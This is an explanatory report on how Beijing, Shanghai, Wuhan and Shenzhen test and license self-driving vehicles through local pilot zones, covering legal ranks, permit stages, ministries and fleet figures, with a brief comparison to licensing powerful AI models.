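# Chinese City Pilot Zones for Self-Driving Vehicles as a Model for Testing and Licensing AI

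## How China tries out rules in selected cities

Several Chinese cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen, let companies test self-driving vehicles on public roads and later sell rides in them. The companies need local permits because national traffic law is still written for human drivers. In August 2026, the US-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law* reported that autonomous vehicles operated in China only under local pilot arrangements, and that the national legislature had begun to review a draft traffic law with a chapter on such vehicles. A pilot zone here means an area where a local government may allow an activity that national rules do not yet cover, under conditions it sets.

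China's procedure for self-driving vehicles may help show how it might license powerful AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In both cases officials face software that changes with each update and that nobody can fully check in advance, and in China a local trial has often come before the national rule. The comparison is also open to doubt, because a city can keep a taxi inside a district but cannot do the same with a language model on the internet. How far the comparison holds depends a good deal on the status of a city permit in Chinese law and on what the central government does while the cities experiment.

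### Local trials under central control

In policy experimentation, China's central government lets some localities try a rule, watches what happens, and then extends the rule to the whole country or drops it. The economic study *Policy Experimentation in China* describes how the government has done this since the 1980s, often over several waves.

The usual account of the practice comes from the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, whose *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) described a process that "legitimizes local initiative while maintaining ultimate hierarchical control". A mayor who tries something unusual has some protection because the central government has invited trials, and the central government can risk inviting them because it can stop any it dislikes. *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* (Tsai and Lin, 2022) identifies two elements of the model,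 the pilot projects and their spread "from point to surface". Chinese officials use much the same phrase. Shenzhen Transport Bureau's draft *Implementing Rules for Road Testing and Demonstration Application*, for example, uses it to describe how the city will open its roads to self-driving vehicles, starting with a few roads and then adding more, including more complex ones.

Heilmann's own example was state-owned enterprises. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, Chinese officials ran repeated trials that adjusted these firms' financial incentives and corporate form but left their political protection and privileged finances in place. The trials kept political conflict low but left resources badly allocated. They also got managers and bureaucrats used to new practices, which prepared them for the broad reform that the Asian Financial Crisis and the talks on joining the World Trade Organization finally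 forced. Because the experiments ran for well over a decade and the decisive pressure came from abroad, the case shows that a pilot does not guarantee a national rule will follow soon.

Heilmann's *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* (2008) found that policy experiments stimulated growth where political elites stood to gain from new kinds of business, but largely failed to deliver social goods. Heilmann argues that social goods need active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the central government. Self-driving taxis are a new business that a city may want to attract, but their safety is a social good. If the same pattern holds, the pilots will probably do better at building the industry than at regulating it.

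All this describes the decades before Xi Jinping came to power. Xi's government prefers what it calls "top-level design", but local trials have continued. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*, which draws on two city-level experiments to attract foreign investment, argues that experimenting was once a choice for cities but has become an obligation, because the central government now steers them towards it. *Institutionalized trial and error* describes a turn towards experiments that follow set rules. The self-driving pilots look like this newer kind, with a national framework, application files and fixed reporting dates.

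The city pilots also operate under a national target. Heilmann (2009), in *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty*, attributed the adaptability of China's economic policy to an unusual combination of wide experimentation and long-term priorities. In September 2026, nine central agencies made automated driving an explicit priority, with the goal of large-scale use by 2030. That plan appears in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide built with the help of language models, which refers readers to the official texts for confirmation.

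### Levels of automation and stages of permission

Chinese rules sort vehicles by how much of the driving the machine does. The national standard GB/T 40429-2021 has six levels, from 0 to 5, and broadly matches the scale of the American engineering body SAE. Up to Level 2, a person drives and the system helps. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does all the driving, but only within its design operating conditions, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances its makers designed it for. At Level 5, the system does all the driving without those limits.

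At Level 3, a person must take over when the system signals. If a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue, it reaches a safe state without human help, for instance by pulling over and stopping. A robotaxi is a Level 4 vehicle used as a taxi. Level 5 would cover every road situation that a human driver can handle.

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is a large one legally. A Level 3 car still has someone aboard whom the police can treat as the driver, but an empty robotaxi does not, so there is no one to whom a traffic law written for drivers can apply.

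Permission also comes in stages. In a road test, the company tests its system on approved public roads without offering a public service. In demonstration application, it carries people or goods on a trial basis. Some cities add demonstration operation, in which the company runs a trial service as a business and may charge fares.

### Which office decides what

Three ministries regulate self-driving vehicles, and a robotaxi service falls under all of them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approves vehicle models for production. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, handles number plates, traffic enforcement and crash investigations. The Ministry of Transport regulates commercial passenger and freight transport.

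Cities repeat this division at the local level. Under the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's draft *Implementing Rules for Road Testing, Demonstration Application and Demonstration Operation* (2026), the industry bureau coordinates and checks each vehicle against MIIT's list of approved models, the transport bureau oversees demonstration operation, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and deal with crashes. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's draft *Implementing Measures for Testing and Demonstration* (2026) divide the work in nearly the same way and put the industry side in the lead. Shenzhen's version adds the city's development and reform commission, its economic planning office. These offices review applications together in a local body called the joint working group.

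### What a city's rules can and cannot do

Chinese rules have ranks, and a lower one must conform to those above it. The table follows the description in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

| Type of rule | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Road Traffic Safety Law |
| Local legislation | People's congress of a province or authorised city, or its standing committee | Beijing's regulations on autonomous vehicles |
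| Special-economic-zone legislation | Congress of a city with such a zone, under special authority | Shenzhen's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles |
| Local-government rule | A provincial or city government, by formal order | Shanghai's 2021 order on testing and application |
| Administrative document | Ministries, city bureaus, district governments | Most city implementing rules |

Regulations of the State Council, the national cabinet, rank below national law and above all local rules. From 1980, the central government set aside special economic zones, Shenzhen first among them, for economic reform. Unlike ordinary local legislation, the zones' legislation may adapt specified parts of national law within the zone.

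Administrative documents are the weakest of the five and by far the easiest to issue. They generally cannot create a licence, a penalty or a coercive measure. A city bureau that publishes "trial measures" for robotaxis therefore cannot use them to create a new licence or override a conflicting provision of the Road Traffic Safety Law.

Shanghai has regulated self-driving vehicles with legal instruments of three different ranks. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures for Testing and Application of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (2021) are a formal government rule and cover Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from road test to commercial operation. ("Intelligent connected vehicle" is the official term for cars with automated driving and data links.) Vehicles with no driver were the hardest case legally, and the standing committee of the Shanghai People's Congress (2022) regulated them in one district,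 Pudong, through local legislation, which ranks above a government rule. In October 2026, three city departments issued an administrative document setting out the working procedure. Its draft names the 2021 Measures as its basis.

A document with little legal force of its own can draw authority from the texts it cites, as in Chongqing. The Chongqing Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Rules for Expressway Testing* (2026) begin by listing the texts they are based on: the Road Traffic Safety Law, the Highway Law, the national provisions on vehicle registration, the city's own trial measures and the national trial rules of 2021. Four months later, the standing committee of the city's people's congress enacted legislation on self-driving vehicles.

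China classifies technical standards separately. A mandatory national standard, coded GB, applies to every product that companies make, sell or import in China. A GB/T standard is a recommendation, though a law or permit can require compliance. China issued the first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems in July 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027, so the city pilots developed without one.

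### The 2021 national trial rules

Most city rules add detail to a single national text, which is itself the product of an experiment. Beijing wrote the country's first local rules for road tests in 2017. In April 2018 the three ministries issued national trial rules on road testing, and localities began to add their own detail. According to MIIT's explanation of the later revision, more than 26 provinces and cities had detailed rules, over 400 test plates had been issued, and testing had covered more than two million kilometres. Some places had gone beyond the national text. Guangzhou and Changsha let companies test with nobody in the driver's seat, and at least nine places, including Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen, had begun demonstration application, a stage the 2018 road-test rules did not yet cover. In June 2019 the ministries asked localities to report on their tests, and in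 November they began revising the national rules.

The new rules came out on 27 July 2021 and took effect on 1 September. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, they cover both road tests and demonstration application. The rules thus made what the cities had tried a national category. The applicant must be a legal entity registered in China, and an accredited outside laboratory must test the automated functions before the company applies for a road test.

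MIIT's consultation draft of the rules (2021) describes the procedure in detail, though the final version differs in places. Under the draft, provincial and city authorities could write implementing rules and run the procedure themselves. A company first tested its vehicle on closed ground. The laboratory checked eight general items, such as how the vehicle responded to traffic lights, pedestrians and a human taking back control, plus any items specific to the conditions the vehicle was designed to operate in. The company then applied to the local authorities, showing how those conditions matched the roads it wanted to use and providing at least five million yuan of accident cover per vehicle. If the authorities agreed, they issued a notice that named the vehicle, the driver, the roads and the dates, normally for no more than eighteen months. The company took this notice to the traffic police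 to get the temporary number plate that every vehicle needed before going on the road.

The trial rules were a weak document, but they could control a dangerous activity because test vehicles needed a plate. National registration rules already provided for temporary plates for test vehicles, so the trial rules could attach new conditions to an existing permission instead of creating a licence. They also left traffic law unchanged. The draft required a driver inside the vehicle who watched the road throughout, and if the vehicle broke a traffic rule, the police dealt with that driver under ordinary law. A city that wanted to license AI models would need a similar permission to build on, and models have no equivalent of the number plate.

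To move up to demonstration application, a vehicle needed a total of 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of automated driving on the roads in question, with no traffic offence and no crash for which it was responsible. At an average of 25 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 1,000 kilometres in 40 hours, so hardly any company would need to complete the 240. Forty hours of driving will expose a system that misreads traffic lights but reveal almost nothing about rare crashes. Xiamen's 2026 draft, based on the final rules, keeps the same threshold but replaces the notice with a safety self-declaration by the company.

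The draft also gave the central government oversight by requiring local authorities to report to the three ministries every June and December on the tests in their area. A company with a valid notice from one city could apply in another without repeating the general tests, though the second city could add tests for its own traffic.

### Pilot zone, sandbox and licence

An ordinary licence is set out in settled law. Anyone who meets the conditions can apply, and the licence is valid wherever that law applies. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for self-driving vehicles in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the vehicle and its technology, its Public Utilities Commission issues permits for carrying passengers, and a company that sells rides needs both. Other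 American states require less. Arizona and Washington accept the company's own certification but impose reporting duties, and Georgia and North Carolina have no special programme.

To a company, a Chinese city permit may feel much like a Californian one, since both come in stages and require an official review first, but the legal basis is different. The Chinese permit covers roads that the city has chosen, under rules that often have an end date. Xinjiang's 2026 measures last two years and Shanghai's last five. Ahsan and colleagues class China as a case of centralised national control but also list fragmentation between cities among its weaknesses. This apparently contradictory combination is roughly what Heilmann's model predicts.

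A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms try a product under supervision with some existing rules relaxed. A pilot zone tests the rule along with the product, and a good result is a rule that other places can adopt. In the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's explanation of the zone's overall plan (2021), Beijing's officials justified their zone on the grounds that new technology is generally ahead of government policy, so the city would build a set of policies somewhat ahead of current practice.

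Pilots and sandboxes can overlap. The 2021 draft offered sandbox-style relief inside a pilot by letting a vehicle miss individual items of the compulsory inspection if its automated system made them impossible to meet and the company could prove that safety had not suffered. A separate national pilot, which four ministries announced in November 2023, also combines licensing with limits on where vehicles can operate. Caixin Global's *New Pilot Program Aims to Speed Up Commercialization of Self-Driving Tech* (2023) reported that vehicles could operate in designated areas once their manufacturers and operators had a regulatory permit. MIIT's implementation guide for that pilot first requires approval of the manufacturer and its product, as an ordinary vehicle licence would, and then confines the approved vehicle to a limited area of one city.

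## What Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen allow on their roads

Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and Shenzhen all move companies through the stages described above, but law and practice developed in a different order in each, so a city's legal powers are a poor guide to which vehicles operate there. Shenzhen passed China's first local law on self-driving vehicles in 2022, but until July 2026 that law required Level 4 cars in ordinary use to have a driver. Wuhan had more than 400 driverless taxis on its roads in October 2024, about five months before its law took effect.

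### Beijing

*Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* (Yu, Zhu and Zheng, 2024) traces the city's policy on self-driving vehicles back to 2015. In September 2020 Beijing launched its High-level Autonomous Driving Demonstration Zone around Yizhuang, the south-eastern suburb where the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area is located. By October 2024, according to Xinhua's *Beijing Plans to Vastly Expand Autonomous Driving Test Area* (2024), the city had fitted out 600 square kilometres with "intelligent infrastructure", which generally means roadside sensors, computers and radio links. Wang Lei, who heads the zone's work office, said the zone would expand to about 3,000 square kilometres between the fourth and sixth ring roads.

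The zone ran for more than four years without a local law. Yu and colleagues thought a national law was premature and argued that local legislation could build experience for one. The standing committee of Beijing's people's congress passed a local law on 31 December 2024, a day after Wuhan announced its own. Zhai (2025), in *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing*, treated the two laws as new approval for driverless vehicles.

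Beijing's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulations* (2024), in force since 1 April 2025, divide responsibility among the industry, transport and police departments, as other cities do. The economy and information technology bureau handles road tests and demonstration application, and the transport bureau handles the operating services that may follow. The three departments draft a list of roads to open, considering the state of the technology, the roadside equipment and the effect on other traffic, and the city government approves and publishes it.

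Beijing allows self-driving private cars, buses, taxis, rental cars, freight vehicles, shuttles, street cleaners and security patrol vehicles, but not school buses or vehicles carrying dangerous goods. The transport bureau and its partners also set the total number of vehicles for each use according to what the roads can carry, so the city can cap robotaxis as many cities cap ordinary taxis.

Beijing follows the two trial stages with a "road application pilot", which is roughly equivalent to demonstration operation elsewhere. The vehicle must first pass a safety assessment, which may involve a panel of experts or an accredited laboratory. It then qualifies for an autonomous-vehicle number plate, which replaces the temporary test plate used in the earlier stages. The operator needs a separate qualification from the transport bureau and must show, among other things, that it has suitable safety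 staff, an emergency plan and the means to pay for any harm.

Because the regulations are local legislation, they can also set penalties. A company that runs a road application pilot without permission forfeits the income and may be fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. That sum is trivial for a large technology firm, so the main deterrent is presumably the loss of future permits.

Beijing put the details of the trial stages in the trial measures of October 2025, which rank below its regulations. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the measures cover Levels 3 to 5, require companies to test with a safety officer before testing without one, and recognise results from other places. The regulations also require the bureaus to publish a yearly assessment of the whole programme, which the city may use to change the list of open roads.

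In September 2024 Beijing began shuttle tests at Daxing International Airport and Beijing South Railway Station, and let robotaxis onto several expressways and ring roads. In January 2025 the robotaxi company Pony.ai started tests with nobody in the driver's seat on nearly 90 kilometres of these roads, as described in *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025). These tests began almost three months before the local law took effect. Pony.ai's cars could use the airport routes from seven in the morning until one at night, but the station routes only from nine to five. The permission set the roads, the hours and the position of the safety officer, and Beijing could relax each separately.

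By October 2024 the demonstration zone had given road-test permits to 33 companies for nearly 900 vehicles, which had driven over 32 million kilometres. In July 2026 the trade outlet Internet Info Agency (2026) put Beijing's totals at more than 1,500 test licences and over 65 million kilometres, about double the distance 21 months earlier. Beijing's share of all test driving in China hardly changed, at more than a quarter in 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in 2026, so test driving in the rest of the country grew almost as fast.

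Beijing now runs regular self-driving shuttles at both of its main airports and at several tourist sites. It is also a test bed for Level 3 cars. Since January 2026, the Arcfox Alpha S, made by the Beijing carmaker BAIC, has been in a large pilot on designated stretches of road, including two of the expressways that Pony.ai had used.

### Shanghai

Shanghai's rules came in three layers over nearly five years. The city government's 2021 Measures took effect in February 2022. Pudong's law, the first in China to deal only with driverless vehicles, followed in February 2023, and the working procedure came in October 2026. The city has begun to revise the 2021 Measures.

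The October 2026 procedure also shows that Shanghai can authorise robotaxis under its own rules only as far as demonstration operation. Before a vehicle can enter ordinary commercial service, MIIT must list its model in the national catalogue, and the operator needs the usual vehicle registration and transport permits. The city's new taxi ordinance of 20 November 2026 probably does little to change this, since its October draft supported automated driving only in general terms and kept the ordinary permits for taxi firms, drivers and vehicles.

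In Shanghai, a working group of city departments promotes the tests and publishes the results. Its *Shanghai Intelligent Connected Vehicle Development Report* (2026) gives the most complete figures for any of the four cities, though it is promotional. By the end of 2025, Shanghai had opened 3,173 roads totalling 5,238.82 kilometres and covering about a third of the city's area. A company can now get access to open roads in every district with one application.

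Shanghai's districts have specialised. Pudong has opened nearly all its roads to self-driving vehicles, apart from some in the financial quarter of Lujiazui. Jiading, in the north-west, and the Lin-gang development area, on the coast, host taxis, buses and heavy lorries. Fengxian runs a self-driving line in its rapid bus system, and Minhang has opened roads around the Hongqiao transport hub. The city has also linked Jiading's test roads to those of Taicang and Kunshan, in neighbouring Jiangsu province, and is extending mutual recognition of test qualifications across the region.

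By the end of 2025, Shanghai had issued permits of all kinds to 932 vehicles from 41 firms. These vehicles had driven more than 34.55 million kilometres in about 1.88 million hours, an average of about 18 kilometres an hour. The Chinese report gives the 932 vehicles as a running total, but an English summary on the city's website, *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), gives them as the number licensed in 2025 alone.

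A much smaller group had reached demonstration operation, for which Shanghai issued the first permits in July 2025. By the end of the year, 13 consortia held permits for 192 vehicles, which had completed about 556,000 orders. Each consortium pairs a technology firm with an established transport operator, so the city always has a partner that knows how to run a fleet. Permits may allow both taxis and lorries to run with an empty driver's seat.

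Shanghai has been slow to take people out of its self-driving port lorries, even where the rules allow it. The lorries at Yangshan, the deep-water container port, have covered more than 800,000 kilometres in automated mode. The driver's seat was empty for about 40,000 of those kilometres, and nobody was aboard for about 5,200, well under one per cent of the total. The working group also reports that Fengxian's bus line had no accidents in 45,000 kilometres, though that is too short a distance to judge the risk of rare crashes with much confidence.

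Shanghai wants to have the basis of a world-leading zone for highly automated driving by 2027, according to the city's *Model-Speed Smart Travel* action plan (2026). The plan calls for more than 5,000 kilometres of open road by then, but the working group's figures show that the city had already passed that length when three departments issued the plan in January 2026. The harder target is to carry more than six million passengers.

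### Wuhan

The state-owned carmaker Dongfeng is based in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. A national test zone for connected vehicles operates in the city's economic and technological development zone. China Daily's *WEDZ pioneers smart vehicles, intelligent infrastructure* (2025) says it has the country's largest area of 5G links between vehicles and roads and more than 100 kinds of trial use.

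Among the pilot cities, Wuhan is best known for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the internet company Baidu. In August 2022 Baidu announced that Wuhan and Chongqing had granted it China's first permits to charge the public for rides with no staff in the car. The Wuhan service began with five cars, which ran in the daytime on 13 square kilometres of the development zone. According to Xinhua's *China's burgeoning autonomous driving industry fuels robotaxi use, development* (2025), by October 2024 it had more than 400 fully driverless vehicles in the city and covered over 3,000 square kilometres, which is more than a third of the municipality.

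Shenzhen's Transport Bureau, in an explanatory note on its own rules, counted just over 710 licences for fully driverless vehicles in all of China in 2024. If each licence covered one vehicle, a single company in Wuhan was running more than half of those vehicles.

It is not obvious why this happened in Wuhan. The city had a carmaker, a test zone and, from May 2022, a local standard for grading the risk of a road before opening it to tests. But Shanghai had all three too, with a grading standard from 2020. The difference visible in the numbers is that Wuhan let one operator add hundreds of driverless cars, whereas Shanghai's 192 vehicles in demonstration operation at the end of 2025 belonged to 13 consortia.

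Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan grew large on permits from officials, before the city had a local law on self-driving vehicles. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so their congresses can legislate alone, but Wuhan's legislation needs the approval of Hubei province. The city's standing committee adopted its regulations in August 2024, Hubei's standing committee approved them in November, and they took effect on 1 March 2025. Their official title refers to "promoting the development" of connected vehicles, while Shenzhen's refers to "administration". Amara, in *China's Wuhan city issues regulations to promote intelligent connected vehicle development*, lists innovation, infrastructure and wider use of the technology among their aims. The regulations also gave the existing industry a firmer legal basis.

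The size of the fleet also meant that one company's fault could block roads across the city. On 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stalled in the middle of traffic in Wuhan (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). More than 100 stopped, according to *Self-Driving Licences Reportedly Suspended after Apollo Go's Mass Failure* (Gioino, Fortune China, 2026), which also cites a Bloomberg report that the authorities then stopped issuing new licences. The pause kept robotaxi companies from adding cars or moving into new cities.

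### Shenzhen

Shenzhen has more legal freedom than the other three cities because it is a special economic zone. Under their opening article, its *Regulations on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (amended 2026) need only follow the "basic principles" of laws and administrative regulations, whereas Beijing's regulations rest on the "relevant laws and administrative regulations" themselves.

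Shenzhen has used this freedom to approve vehicles itself. Elsewhere, a new model must be listed in MIIT's national catalogue before anyone can sell or register it, but Shenzhen keeps its own catalogue as an alternative. The city's industry bureau first drafts a local technical standard for self-driving vehicles. A manufacturer then submits its documents for review and its vehicle for testing at a laboratory that the bureau recognises. If the vehicle meets the standard, the bureau lists it, and may limit where and how people use the model. The police can then register the vehicle under measures in force since March 2026, but an operator still needs transport permits to carry paying passengers. A listing in Shenzhen's catalogue gives no right to register the car in another city.

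The regulations also settle who is liable when a car has no driver. If a Level 4 vehicle commits a traffic offence while driving itself, the police take action against its owner or manager, but penalty points on a driving licence do not apply. The owner or manager also pays for any damage for which the vehicle is responsible, and can then claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused it. These rules fill a gap in traffic law, which was written for human drivers, but they apply only inside the zone.

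Shenzhen's original 2022 regulations required a driver in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and allowed an empty driver's seat only at Level 5, which no company had reached. They also defined Level 4 as a system whose driver might have to take over on request, contrary to the usual meaning. In May 2026 the city's standing committee replaced the regulations' definitions with the national standard's and dropped the driver requirement for Level 4, effective 1 July. Most Level 4 cars must still have manual controls.

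Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026) calls Shenzhen's amendment the first major revision of the country's earliest local law on autonomous vehicles. The amendment lets the city government open all of Shenzhen to road tests and demonstration applications, whereas before it could open only districts with fairly good roadside infrastructure. However, vehicles without a driver may use only the areas and roads that the traffic police designate.

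The transport bureau leads the daily work in Shenzhen, whereas industry authorities lead on tests in Beijing and Shanghai. With three other departments, the bureau issued Shenzhen's detailed rules in October 2022 and later revised them. Shenzhen had the widest legal powers, but its officials thought it was catching up with other cities. In an unusually frank note on the revision, the bureau said that Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou kept updating their policies, that driverless operation had become a focus of competition between places, and that Shenzhen needed to learn from those three cities. The bureau wanted to cut the cost of applying, recognise tests from other cities and attract companies.

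Shenzhen's revised rules, in force since 1 June 2026, open roads in tiers. The Transport Bureau's draft had four grades, from low to very high complexity. A company would start on the simplest roads and could apply for the next grade only after passing a review, and officials could move it back down if they found safety problems. The city already had trial *Technical Guidelines for Opening Roads*, which set measurable indicators of a road's complexity. For driverless vehicles, the draft put goods before passengers and limited a company's first application to ten passenger vehicles or twenty goods vehicles. The company could add more only after covering a set distance with a clean record. Under a similar cap, Apollo Go could still have begun in Wuhan with five cars, but it would have had to apply again for each expansion.

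Momenta, a developer of driving software, was one of the first companies to enter under the new rules. It announced in July 2026 that it had won approval for road tests, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). The national pause that Bloomberg reported in the spring therefore either had ended by then or did not cover every kind of permit.

Shenzhen's law also lets districts write their own rules for opening all their roads, with the city's approval. Pingshan, in the east, has had a district-wide scheme since May 2026. A joint working group under the district's development and reform bureau reviews applications for tests, demonstrations and paid pilots, including those with nobody in the driver's seat. Companies must still meet national and city requirements, and the district opens its more complex roads in stages. Pingshan requires at least ten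 million yuan of liability cover per vehicle for tests on motorways and expressways, twice the five million in the city's draft.

Pingshan also has separate rules for what Chinese officials call functional driverless vehicles, which are small electric machines with no cab or driver's seat, used mostly for deliveries and street cleaning. They need at least three million yuan of insurance and usually may not exceed 45 kilometres an hour. The neighbouring district of Longgang has had its own measures for such vehicles since July 2026. These cover deliveries, mobile shops and security patrols but not street cleaning, so a company with a driverless street sweeper can seek a permit under Pingshan's rules but not under Longgang's measures.

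Small driverless delivery vehicles are already common in Shenzhen. In May 2026 they travelled 182,000 kilometres and made 2.82 million deliveries, according to *Rectification shows effectiveness, complaint and accident rates of functional unmanned vehicles* (2026), which drew on figures from a local industry association. The association also said that complaints from residents had fallen sharply after a campaign to correct problems. The city's declared aim is faster commercial operation. GMT8 Press's *Shenzhen* (2026) describes a March work plan to try out self-driving technology in buses, taxis, ride-hailing and deliveries.

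### The four cities side by side

The cities cannot be ranked by their published totals because they count different things. Beijing counted vehicles in 2024 and licences in 2026, and one vehicle may need several licences over the years. Shanghai's total includes every vehicle that ever held a permit, including lorries and buses. Wuhan's total is one company's working fleet on one date. Distance is a little easier to compare. Beijing's test vehicles had averaged about 36,000 kilometres each by October 2024, and Shanghai's about 37,000 by the end of 2025.

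Wuhan allowed driverless taxis, and Beijing allowed expressway tests with an empty driver's seat, before passing the local laws that now govern them. Until then, officials relied on permits and test plates. Shenzhen wrote its law first, but had to amend it before its robotaxis could go into ordinary use without a driver. Legislation added fines in Beijing and a rule on who is liable in Shenzhen.

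| | Beijing | Shanghai | Wuhan | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Local law, in force April 2025; trial measures, October 2025 | City government rule, February 2022; Pudong law, February 2023; working procedure, October 2026 | Local law with provincial approval, in force March 2025 | Special-zone law, August 2022, amended July 2026; city rules, June 2026; Pingshan and Longgang rules, May and July 2026 |
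| **Main institutions** | Economy and information technology bureau, transport bureau, traffic police; demonstration zone office | Joint working group of industry, transport and police departments | City and provincial legislatures; national test zone in the development zone | Transport bureau, with industry bureau and traffic police; district working group in Pingshan |
| **Area and roads** | 600 sq km equipped, about 3,000 planned (October 2024) | 5,238.82 km of road, about a third of the city (end of 2025) | Apollo Go service area over 3,000 sq km (October 2024) | Roads open in tiers (since June 2026); citywide opening possible (since July 2026) |
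| **Firms and vehicles** | 33 firms, nearly 900 vehicles, 32 million km (October 2024); over 1,500 licences, 65 million km (July 2026) | 41 firms, 932 vehicles, 34.55 million km (running totals, end of 2025) | Over 400 driverless Apollo Go cars (October 2024); over 100 stalled at once (31 March 2026) | Delivery vehicles: 182,000 km, 2.82 million deliveries (May 2026) |
| **Driverless or paid service** | Empty driver's seat in tests on nearly 90 km of fast roads (January 2025); airport shuttles (July 2026) | 192 vehicles in demonstration operation, 556,000 orders (end of 2025) | Paid rides with no staff aboard (since August 2022) | Level 4 without a driver on roads the police designate (since July 2026); paid pilots in Pingshan (since May 2026) |
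| **Declared aim** | A place at the forefront of the technology (October 2024) | A world-leading zone by 2027 (January 2026) | Development of the industry (law of March 2025) | Faster commercial operation (March 2026) |

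## Moving from a first road test to a paid driverless service

Suppose a company owns five identical Level 4 cars and wants to run them as paid taxis in Pingshan, the Shenzhen district with its own scheme for tests and paid pilots. Before it can apply to do so, it must pass a test on closed ground, get officials to confirm its plans, collect temporary number plates and drive on public roads with a person at the wheel. It must then repeat much of this with the driver's seat empty. The other three cities put companies through a broadly similar sequence, though the steps have different names and some later ones come in a different order.

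### The closed-course test and the application file

An accredited laboratory first tests the cars away from traffic. The Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's draft *Technical Specification for Closed Test Site of Intelligent Connected Vehicle* lists the tests for passenger cars. They cover the traffic lights, pedestrians and human takeover in the national rules, as well as obstacles, cyclists, other vehicles and sudden hazards. They also cover the minimal-risk manoeuvre a car performs when it cannot continue, such as pulling over and stopping. Further tests cover driverless operation and the data link between the car and remote computers.

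The draft puts its methods for testing at night and in special weather in an informative annex, which in a Chinese standard normally gives guidance rather than requirements. So a car could presumably pass mainly on its performance in daylight and ordinary weather.

The company may not have to take all five cars through the full programme. Since July 2026, Shenzhen's regulations have required the transport bureau to support batch testing of vehicles that share a model, architecture and system. This saves money and is reasonable as long as the cars are identical, including their software.

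The company then puts the laboratory's report into an application file. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's 2026 draft, which applies the same national rules as the four cities, lists the file's other contents: an inspection certificate, proof of insurance, an account of the company's own simulations and closed-site tests, and a cybersecurity risk assessment if the car is connected or someone can control it remotely. The file also includes a test plan that an outside body has already reviewed. The plan names the roads, times and test items, explains how the company will judge the results, and lists the risks with a response to each.

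The main document in the file is the safety self-declaration, in which the company states which roads it will use and for how long. In Shenzhen, the company cannot start until the city departments have confirmed its application and the traffic police have issued plates. Despite the declaration's name, this differs from Arizona, where the company certifies itself. The declaration leaves the company responsible, but officials can still refuse the application.

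### Who reviews the application

In Shenzhen, companies apply to the city's joint working group. Under the Shenzhen Transport Bureau's draft of the city rules, companies would in principle apply through one online government platform, and officials would use it to decide and supervise. In Pingshan, the district's own group assesses the risk of the proposed roads and confirms the declaration.

Few officials in a joint working group can judge driving software themselves. Beijing's 2020 trial rules therefore split the work among three bodies. An outside organisation received the applications, tracked the tests and collected the data. A committee of experts in transport, communications, cars, electronics, computing and law wrote an opinion on each application. The joint working group then decided, and recorded its decision in its meeting minutes. Unless the city published those minutes, a rejected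 company or a worried resident had little to examine.

A company that has already tested in another city can shorten the process. In Shenzhen, it may submit its original application, its test records from the other city and a new self-declaration for Shenzhen's roads. The city departments still have to confirm the application.

Companies may still deal with several offices for one service. At Shanghai's annual political meetings, Sun Yin, chairman of the Eastern Hongqiao Group, called for a pilot zone in the city's Changning district with one-stop approval, so that companies would not have to "jump through multiple hoops" (Lu, 2026, *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*).

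### Temporary plates and the road test

Once the departments have confirmed the application, the traffic police issue a temporary plate for each car. Under Xiamen's draft, the plate is valid only for the roads and dates in the self-declaration. When the plate expires, the company can get another without repeating the laboratory tests if the declaration is still valid and the car's configuration has not changed. If it has, a laboratory must test the changes. Shanghai lets companies extend their declarations, generally by no more than 18 months at a time.

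The company can now drive on public roads, with a person in the driver's seat. Shenzhen's departments choose the roads, areas and hours, publish them and put up signs. The company may not disrupt normal traffic, carry dangerous goods or run an illegal transport business. If a company tests without permission, the police impound its vehicles and fine it between 100,000 and 500,000 yuan, well above Beijing's fines for an unauthorised road application pilot. For a small firm, losing the cars would probably be worse than the fine.

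The company has to pass another review before its vehicles can drive on more complex roads. Shenzhen's draft *Technical Guidelines for Opening Roads* assess the applicant as well as the road, and favour metrics that the city's monitoring platform can collect automatically, so officials depend less on what the company chooses to report.

### Carrying passengers, then emptying the driver's seat

The next stage is demonstration application, which usually requires meeting the national condition of 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres of road tests with a clean record. Xiamen's draft also limits the trial to roads on which the cars have already completed their tests. In Shenzhen, the company must warn passengers of the risks in writing beforehand. Several firms may apply together, so a software developer can apply with a taxi operator.

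A company needs separate permission to take the person out of the driver's seat. Pingshan asks the company to have a remote system for monitoring each car and intervening, along with plans for risk, cybersecurity and data security. Chinese cities had opened about 9,800 kilometres of road to vehicles with nobody aboard by the end of 2024, according to the Shenzhen Transport Bureau's explanatory note.

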